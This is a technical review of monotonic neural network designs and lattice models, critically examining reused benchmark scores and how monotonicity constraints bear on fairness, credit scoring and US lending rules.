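The slope of f in a monotonic input is therefore between 0 and 2λ. With λ = 1, if g falls at a rate of 0.3, f rises at a rate of 0.7. The method scales down the weights in each layer so that g cannot amplify a change in any input by more than a factor of λ.

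If a monotonic input has no effect on the output, g must fall at exactly the maximum rate to cancel the added term. ReLU units make this difficult because they are flat for negative inputs. Under such a limit with λ = 1, a ReLU network cannot reproduce |x|. The method therefore uses units that sort small groups of values, which pass on every change at full strength. With one way of scaling the weights, such networks can provably approximate any monotonic function with bounded slope. Another way worked better in the experiments, but there is no proof for it yet.

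The slope limit also applies to the unrestricted inputs, so a small measurement error cannot change the output much. This mattered for the original application, selecting particle collisions at CERN's LHCb experiment. Heavy particles of interest tend to travel farther before they decay, but an unconstrained network rejected candidates that had travelled very far. The monotonic network accepted them, though it found a few percent fewer of the particles overall. LHCb adopted the method to filter about 40 terabits of data per second.

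### Letting the sign of a weight choose the activation

In 2025, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* showed that Runje and Shankaranarayana's bounded units are unnecessary in theory and that the number of layers does not have to grow with the number of inputs. An activation saturates on one side if it levels off there, as ReLU does on the left and its reflection does on the right. The paper proves that four layers with non-negative weights can fit any monotonic function at any finite set of points, if the activations in the three hidden layers saturate on alternating sides. Mikulincer and Reichman had proved the same four-layer bound in 2022 for units that are either on or off, which gradient descent cannot train.

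The proof constructs the network with weights so large that the hidden units act almost like switches. It first sorts the points by target value.

- The first layer separates pairs of points. If one point has a higher target value than another, it must be larger in at least one input, so a unit with non-negative weights can tell them apart.
- The second layer combines these units into a region for each point, which contains that point and excludes all the points after it in the order.
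- The third layer combines the regions into a switch for each point, which is on for that point and all later ones.
- The output layer adds up the increases. For target values of 2, 5 and 6, it starts at 2, adds 3 from the second point onwards and adds another 1 at the third. Because the points are in order, no increase is negative.

Changing the signs of the weights has the same effect as reflecting the activation, because −ReLU(−x) = min(0, x). Two layers of non-positive weights with ReLU between them therefore match two layers of non-negative weights with a reflected ReLU between them. As a result, four ReLU layers with non-positive weights can approximate any monotonic function, while ReLU layers with non-negative weights can approximate only convex ones.

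The practical version learns the signs of the weights during training. A positive weight multiplies ReLU(x), and a negative weight multiplies ReLU(−x). For example, a weight of 2 contributes 2 ReLU(x), which is flat below zero and rises above it. A weight of −2 contributes −2 ReLU(−x), which rises up to zero and is flat above it. Neither contribution ever decreases as x increases, so the network is monotonic whatever the signs. The weights need no constraints during training, and the usual random starting weights worked in the experiments.

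One group, Yanagisawa, Miyaguchi and Katsuki, continued with lattices and published a hierarchical lattice layer in 2022. Kim and Lee write in *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks* (2024) that this layer extends the DLN to high-dimensional inputs, but that its computation still grows considerably with the number of monotonic features. Their own network keeps weights positive by using exp(w) in place of w, and caps its ReLU units at 1 so that each has both a convex and a concave bend. Training took about 20 seconds whether 1 or 20 features were monotonic.

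### Where the DLN scores came from

The table below compares published scores. The Blog Feedback column shows root-mean-square error and the Auto MPG column shows mean squared error, so lower is better for both. The other columns show accuracy.

| Network | COMPAS | Blog Feedback | Loan Defaulter | Auto MPG | Heart Disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLN | 67.9% ± 0.3 | 0.161 | 65.1% | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86% ± 2 |
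| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% ± 0.1 | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89% ± 1 |
| Reflected activations | 69.2% ± 0.2 | 0.154 | 65.3% | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89% ± 0 |
| Slope bound | 69.3% ± 0.1 | 0.160 | 65.4% | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90% ± 2 |
| Scalable monotonic network | 69.3% ± 0.9 | 0.150 | 65.0% | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 88% ± 4 |
| Activation chosen by sign | 69.5% ± 0.1 | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94% ± 1 |

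The first three scores in the DLN row of *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2020, and the other two are identical to those Sivaraman and colleagues published the same year. Runje and Shankaranarayana print the same five scores, as do Kim and Lee, and both pairs credit them to earlier papers. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* shows only the best earlier method for each data set, which leaves out the DLN, but its numbers for competing methods also come from the two 2020 papers. None of the four later papers reports a new DLN run.

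Some numbers changed when later papers copied them. Liu and colleagues' certified network had an error of 0.158 on Blog Feedback, but the 2025 table lists it as 0.159. Its spread on COMPAS went from 0.2 points to 0.9 in Kim and Lee's table. Runje and Shankaranarayana repeat, almost word for word, Sivaraman and colleagues' criticism that lattices are structurally rigid. They call the DLN the most widely used method in practice but give no figures to support this.

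Reusing scores is reasonable when everyone uses the same data. Runje and Shankaranarayana kept the original training and test splits, and Liu and colleagues supplied their exact version of the loan data for the slope-bound experiments. But Kim and Lee used five-fold cross-validation, so they tested their network on different cases from those used to test the DLN. The bigger problem is that the DLN's scores depend on how well two other groups tuned it in 2020.

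Non-negative networks, one of the oldest designs in the field, scored better in a newer run. In 2020, Liu and colleagues gave this baseline the same structure as their own ReLU network and reported 67.3% on COMPAS. The 2025 table gives 69.3% for a version with sigmoid activations. On Blog Feedback, the error fell from 0.168 to 0.154. The two-point gain on COMPAS is larger than the gap between the DLN and the best method in the table. Nobody knows whether a DLN would improve as much if someone tuned it again.

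### How much the scores can show

The COMPAS test set in Liu and colleagues' experiments contains 1,235 people. At 69% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,235), or about 1.3 percentage points. The DLN and the best 2025 method differ by 1.6 points, or about 20 people. If each method had its own random sample of 1,235 people, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

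A paired comparison on the same people would be more sensitive, because it depends only on the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong. If these cases made up 5% of the people, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, and a gap of 1.6 points would be fairly convincing. If they made up 20%, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the same gap would not be convincing. The papers do not report these counts, so readers cannot make the comparison.

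The ± figures are not enough to answer this question, because most of them measure only how much a model's score varies when it is retrained. Runje and Shankaranarayana ran each model ten times and reported the best five runs, which improves the reported average and narrows the spread. Kim and Lee used cross-validation, so their test cases also changed between runs. Their spread on COMPAS is 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for the other networks in the table, which suggests that the choice of test cases affects the score more than the random start does.

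COMPAS is also a poor test of a model's flexibility. The slope-bound network scored 69.3% with 37 parameters, the number in a network with two hidden layers of two units each, while the DLN had 31,403. If 37 parameters are enough, the DLN's lower score probably comes from overfitting or poor tuning, so it is weak evidence that lattices are too rigid.

Loan Defaulter has the largest test set, with 70,212 cases, so the standard error is only about 0.2 points. The networks in the table barely differ on it, all scoring between 65.0% and 65.4%. A 69-parameter version of the slope-bound network that uses only a few of the features reached 65.3%. The reduction in size, which saves memory and computation on each prediction, is therefore much better established than any gain in accuracy.

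The DLN is clearly behind on Auto MPG, where its error is at least 59% higher than each of the four newer designs' errors. But this data set has only 398 cars, and poor tuning in the COMET comparison may explain part of the DLN's error. Heart Disease has 303 patients, so if a fifth of them form the test set, the eight-point gap between the DLN and the best method amounts to about five patients.

The comparison on the chest X-ray data is fairer than the one in 2020. With fixed image features, the slope-bound network scored 67.6%, while the DLN scored 65.4% with the same kind of features. Training the image network as well raised the slope-bound score to 70.0%. This is some evidence for the newer design, although the test set has only 1,122 cases and the DLN score is again the original one from Liu and colleagues.

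None of the four later papers includes an unconstrained neural network in its comparison on these public data sets. Kim and Lee did test one on artificial data, using a function of five inputs that is monotonic in two of them and adding increasing amounts of noise. At a high noise level, the ordinary network's test error was nearly seven times its training error, while the monotonic network's two errors stayed close. The monotonic network was also the most accurate when they removed the noise from the test data. These results support the argument of Gupta's group that monotonicity reduces overfitting, at least when the true relationship is monotonic.

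### Lattices in 2025 and 2026

DLNs are still useful for problems that require monotonicity by definition. In probabilistic forecasting, a model predicts a whole distribution instead of a single number. A distribution can be described by the probability that the result will be at or below each possible value. This probability cannot fall as the value rises, but an ordinary network can predict that it does. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses the monotonicity of DLNs to forecast distributions that follow this rule.

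*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains monotonic networks as barrier certificates, functions that prove a system cannot reach an unsafe state. It finds networks with non-negative weights too limited and builds instead on the min-max network, the method that lattices were meant to replace. Its design feeds maxima of increasing linear functions into small monotonic networks, then takes the minimum of their outputs.

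Development of TensorFlow Lattice has slowed. The latest version on TensorFlow's *Releases* page is 2.1.1, which contains only bug fixes. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last code change to July 30, 2024. As of the index's last check in October 2025, the project had 12 open issues and Google had not archived it. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Google promises updates for new Python versions and reviews of critical bug fixes for a list of related projects that does not include TensorFlow Lattice. Users may therefore have to fix incompatibilities with newer software themselves.

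Before this slowdown, the library had gained an experimental lattice layer. Its memory and computation grow linearly instead of exponentially, but the comparisons above include no results for it.

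## Monotonicity in credit, pricing and other regulated decisions, 2017 to 2026

Gupta's group first promoted monotonicity as a way to reduce overfitting and make a model's faults easier to find. In 2020 she and Serena Wang, also at Google, gave an ethical reason for it, arguing that a system that scores people should not penalize anyone for a merit. Researchers in credit scoring went further and described monotonicity as a regulatory requirement. US rules on bank models and credit refusals contain no such general requirement, although one rule about older applicants comes close.

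### A rule against penalizing merit

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, begin with a model that scores job applicants by years of experience. If past decisions discriminated by age, a flexible model may learn to lower the scores of the most experienced applicants. Overfitting may also lower other scores for no reason. A monotonicity constraint prevents both by ensuring that more experience never lowers an applicant's score.

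Wang and Gupta call the constraint deontological because it is a rule about how the model may treat each person, whereas most fairness research sets targets for overall results. They also use it to favour the less fortunate. For example, in a model that ranks schools' funding requests, greater poverty can raise a school's score but never lower it.

Wang and Gupta tested the idea with a very simple TensorFlow Lattice model, which passes each feature through its own calibrator and adds up the results. They first predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores. An ordinary neural network trained on 19,064 students broke the rule for some inputs. For example, among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Wang and Gupta point out that accurate data can also cause this.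 If one large university gave every student a 2.7, that grade would reflect the university's students rather than weak performance.

The other tasks were predicting defaults among 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users and predicting which school projects a donation website would class as "exciting". The table compares the additive model with and without the constraints. Results are accuracy for every task except the school projects, which use AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

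| Task | Features | Constraints | Test score without | Test score with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar exam | 2 | 2 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School projects | 2 | 2 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School projects | 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The constraints made almost no difference in four of the five comparisons, but the full credit model lost 1.16 percentage points of accuracy, or about 70 of 6,000 test cases. Always predicting "no default" would be correct for about 78% of customers, and the constraints removed more than a quarter of the model's advantage over that rule. Wang and Gupta attribute the loss to chance because accuracy on the training data barely changed. They may be right, but they don't report results from repeated splits of the data, which would settle the question.

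Without the monotonicity constraint, the two-feature credit model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on payments than for people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples involved payments three or more months overdue, so the model was fitting a few noisy averages.

### Individual rules and group averages

Statistical parity, a common test of group fairness, requires a model to give different groups the same average score. Wang and Gupta consider a one-sided version, in which the less fortunate group's average must be at least as high as the other group's. A monotonic model can fail this test. In the following invented example, a model funds poorer schools more often than richer ones in each of two states.

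| | State A | State B | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorer schools funded | 30% | 70% | 38% |
| Richer schools funded | 20% | 60% | 52% |

The model obeys the rule for every pair of schools that differ only in wealth, yet richer schools do better on average. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises because 80% of the poorer schools are in state A, where funding is scarce, and 80% of the richer schools are in state B.

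Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity limits such a gap. If scores are never negative, the richer group's average can be at most C times the poorer group's. C is found by dividing each type of case's share of the richer group by its share of the poorer group and taking the largest result. In the example, state B has 80% of the richer schools and 20% of the poorer ones, so C is 4. The bound then allows the richer schools a funding rate of up to 152%, which is no limit at all because a rate can't exceed 100%. The bound is useful only when the groups are similar in their other features.

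In practice the constraints helped somewhat, though the gaps were small to begin with. In the 28-feature school model, the largest gap in favour of a richer group fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points. Among projects that were actually "exciting", the gap fell only from 0.40 to 0.33 points.

Group parity does not guarantee monotonicity either. A model can give two groups equal averages and still penalize individuals by any amount for having good grades. One practical advantage of monotonicity over parity is that a monotonic model stays monotonic when the mix of applicants changes, while a model that gave groups equal averages on last year's applicants may no longer do so.

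Attempts to balance outcomes between groups can give a rejected applicant two grievances. The applicant might have succeeded with the same qualifications in a different group, or with worse qualifications in the same group. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment via Monotonic Fairness*, trained monotonic models to balance outcomes between groups while avoiding both grievances. A constraint on individual treatment can therefore work alongside a group target, and Wang and Gupta also describe the two as complementary.

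### Monotonic models for credit scoring

Lenders have long used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Each feature has one weight, so its effect always has the same direction. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, wanted the accuracy of a neural network without losing this simplicity. Their model gives each feature its own small network and adds the outputs:

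score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

A lender can plot each function separately to see everything the model does with that feature. To make the curves monotonic, Chen and Ye borrowed the penalty on negative slopes from Liu and colleagues' certified networks but left out the solver. Since each function has only one input, they check its slope at evenly spaced points instead. This doesn't prove that the function is monotonic between those points without a limit on how quickly the slope can change, although they call the result certified. The risk is small because the curves are simple, each produced by a network with two hidden units.

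One of their two data sets was the same Taiwanese credit data, with constraints on the same six monthly repayment records. The other was Give Me Some Credit, a public data set from a Kaggle competition. The table gives AUC on test data.

| Model | Taiwan | Give Me Some Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Additive networks, unconstrained | 78.9% | 80.0% |
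| Additive networks, monotonic | 79.2% | 80.0% |

The constraints did not visibly hurt performance. On the Taiwan data, the monotonic model also had a slightly lower classification error than the unconstrained model (17.2% against 17.4%). This makes it more likely that the loss in Wang and Gupta's 24-feature test came from chance or training rather than from the constraints.

In the Taiwan data, the default rate rises until customers are three months behind and then unexpectedly falls at four months. Chen and Ye suggest that debt collectors may have made some of the most overdue customers pay, or that the worst risks never got a card and so are missing from the data. Neither explanation can be tested with these data. If the riskiest people are missing, the constraint corrects for that gap and should improve predictions for new applicants. If collectors get people to pay, the fall is real,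 and a lender that imposes the constraint gives up some accuracy for fairness.

The constraint also permits flat curves, since it prevents a longer payment delay from improving the score but doesn't require the delay to worsen it. Chen and Ye consider it clearly wrong that their monotonic model treated customers almost identically once they were more than two months behind in September.

### Comparing late payments of different lengths

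The Give Me Some Credit dataset has three features that count late payments: those 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late, and 90 or more days late. Ordinary monotonicity requires predicted risk to rise with each count, but doesn't constrain how the three effects compare. A model could therefore treat a payment 30–59 days late as worse than one 60–89 days late, as the unconstrained additive model did.

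Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management*, study constraints between pairs of features. Let a be the number of payments 60–89 days late and b the number 30–59 days late. Adding c payments of the longer kind must raise the predicted risk f at least as much as adding c of the shorter kind:

f(a, b + c) ≤ f(a + c, b)

Under weak pairwise monotonicity, this has to hold only when a and b are equal, while the strong form requires it for all values. Maya Gupta and colleagues had described the strong form in 2020 under the name monotonic dominance.

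The difference matters for people with several late payments. Chen and Ye's additive model with only the weak constraint gave these contributions to predicted risk:

| Number of late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30–59 days late | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days late | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 or more days late | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

When the counts are equal, a longer delay adds more to the total, but this can reverse when the counts differ. A borrower with one payment 60–89 days late and one over 90 days late has a total of 3.1. Another payment 30–59 days late raises it by 0.8, to 3.9. If the borrower waits another month, so that the payment counts as 60–89 days late, the total rises by only 0.3, to 3.4, and the model scores the borrower more favorably for the longer delay.

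If, beyond some number, another payment 60–89 days late adds nothing to the risk, an additive model can satisfy the strong constraint only by ignoring payments 30–59 days late. The constraint doesn't allow a shorter delay to add more risk than a longer one, and an additive model can't adjust the effect of one count according to the others, so the shorter delay must add nothing for any borrower. Chen and Ye solve this by putting all three late-payment counts into one network, so that the effect of each can depend on the others. In the new model, the longer delay scores 3.2 and the shorter one 3.1.

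The extra constraints did not reduce the model's ability to rank borrowers. Its AUC was 80.2%, compared with 80.0% for the weakly constrained model and 79.5% for an ordinary neural network. On COMPAS, where a felony had to count at least as much as a misdemeanour, the new model and an ordinary network both reached 71.9%. The unconstrained additive model had scored three felonies at 0.37 but one felony plus one misdemeanour at 0.65. Chen and Ye suggest that similar errors in credit scoring could encourage borrowers to delay payment, but offer no evidence that anyone has done so. They also note that no method can yet certify all their constraints.

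### What the constraints cost in a larger credit model

The most detailed measurements come from Tan's *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (October 2026), which studies records that change over time, such as monthly balances and missed payments. Its main data set covers 458,913 American Express customers. The performance score combines a measure of ranking with the share of defaults found among the riskiest 4% of customers.

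With 188 features and no constraints, a boosted-tree model scored 0.783. A stricter version kept only the 87 features with a clear expected direction and constrained all of them. It scored about 0.014 lower, a loss of just under 2%. Some of that loss comes from discarding the other 101 features rather than from the constraints. A version that used only 15 summary scores lost about 0.090.

A strict monotonicity rule also excludes volatility. Volatile balances can signal risk, but volatility is not monotonic in the balances, because raising the balance in an unusually low month makes the record less volatile. In Tan's comparison, leaving volatility out of the 15 summaries reduced performance by 0.009 to 0.010. The unconstrained model was more accurate, but when Tan raised individual inputs, its score moved in the wrong direction in 9% to 15% of cases, compared with none for the constrained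 models.

A monotonic recurrent network learned three additional features from the customers' histories, but they recovered only about 5% of what the 15-summary model had lost and did not significantly improve the unconstrained model. Monotonicity also didn't make such features reliable in a crisis. When models trained on mortgages issued up to 2005 were used to predict the performance of those issued in 2007–2009, the features helped or hurt depending on the random seed. They improved the predictions consistently only after Tan made the network's weighting of past events depend on unemployment and house prices.

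### What US rules require

Tan writes that US guidance on model risk turned monotonicity "from a modeling preference to a governance requirement". That guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), never mentions monotonicity. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as OCC 2011-12. Chen and Ye also say that regulators would hardly accept a non-monotonic model.

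The guidance comes closest to addressing monotonicity in its passage on sensitivity analysis, which says that banks should, where appropriate, change a model's inputs slightly and check that the outputs stay within an expected range. It also says that banks should show that a model is conceptually sound and let independent experts challenge it. A credit score that improves when someone misses a payment would be hard to defend in such a review, so monotonicity is a reasonable way to meet these expectations. But practitioners inferred it from the guidance, and a bank could also have defended a non-monotonic relationship with evidence.

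The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention monotonicity either, and it drops the passage on sensitivity analysis. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Tan's paper, published six months after the replacement, still cites the 2011 version.

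Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers refusals of credit. As the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must match the factors the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

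A non-monotonic model can therefore comply. Monotonicity makes the notice more useful, because an applicant who reads "income" as a reason knows that a higher income would not have hurt. One method the CFPB accepts for choosing reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. This is easy with an additive model, which gives every factor its own score, but harder with a lattice, where the effect of one factor depends on others.

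One part of Regulation B resembles a monotonicity constraint. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. A score that never falls with age would satisfy this rule, but the rule doesn't require one. Points could rise until 40 and fall until 61, as long as applicants aged 62 or over got at least as many as 40-year-olds.

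The same section bars lenders from considering race or sex. It also states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", which asks whether a neutral criterion harms one group more than another. It makes an exception for criteria designed or applied as proxies with the intent to favour or disadvantage a group. So the rule, like Wang and Gupta's constraint, is mainly about how lenders treat applicants, not about group averages.

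### Pricing

Liu and colleagues used house prices to show how someone could exploit a model that isn't monotonic. A seller could get a higher valuation for a house with worse features, just as a borrower could gain by paying later. Wang and Gupta suggest other uses for monotonic models, such as an app that recommends babysitters' pay and should never suggest less money for more hours.

These examples are hypothetical, and there is little public evidence that insurers or airlines set prices with lattices or other monotonic networks. The use of monotonic models in credit is better documented. According to Tan, boosted trees with monotonicity constraints are the de facto standard there, and at least one type of monotonic recurrent network is patented and in use. Neither is a lattice model, so their use does not show that lenders adopted DLNs.

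### Constraints that preserve or add bias

A monotonic model can still discriminate through unconstrained features. An address may reveal a person's race, but Wang and Gupta note that their method does not directly apply to inputs without a natural order, such as addresses, photographs or voices. They present monotonicity as one tool among several, and say it is completely effective only if developers identify and constrain every relevant feature.

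Developers can also constrain the wrong feature, as Sivaraman and colleagues warned when they introduced COMET. For example, the 2017 DLN experiments on the Adult income data set imposed four constraints, covering capital gains, weekly hours, education and the gender wage gap. The last prevented the model from ever predicting a lower chance of a high income for a man than for an otherwise identical woman. This constraint may improve predictions by describing average incomes, but it applies to every possible pair of people, so the model could not learn that women earn more in some occupation even if they did in the data. A lender that used such a model to approve loans would also be considering sex, which Regulation B forbids.

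Even a monotonicity constraint on a merit such as grades can be unfair if the model lacks context. If one university grades more generously than another, a rule that favours higher grades also favours the more generous university's students. Adding the university as an input would help, because the rule would then compare students at the same university. Wang and Gupta accept that the choice of inputs matters, and that using grades or test scores at all may raise ethical objections.

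They argue in their defence that monotonicity constraints are fairly easy to explain to people without technical training. An outsider who sees "being male never lowers the score" on a list of constraints can object to it, whereas the same bias would be harder to find among thousands of learned weights. This safeguard works only if the developer publishes the list or lets someone independent review it.
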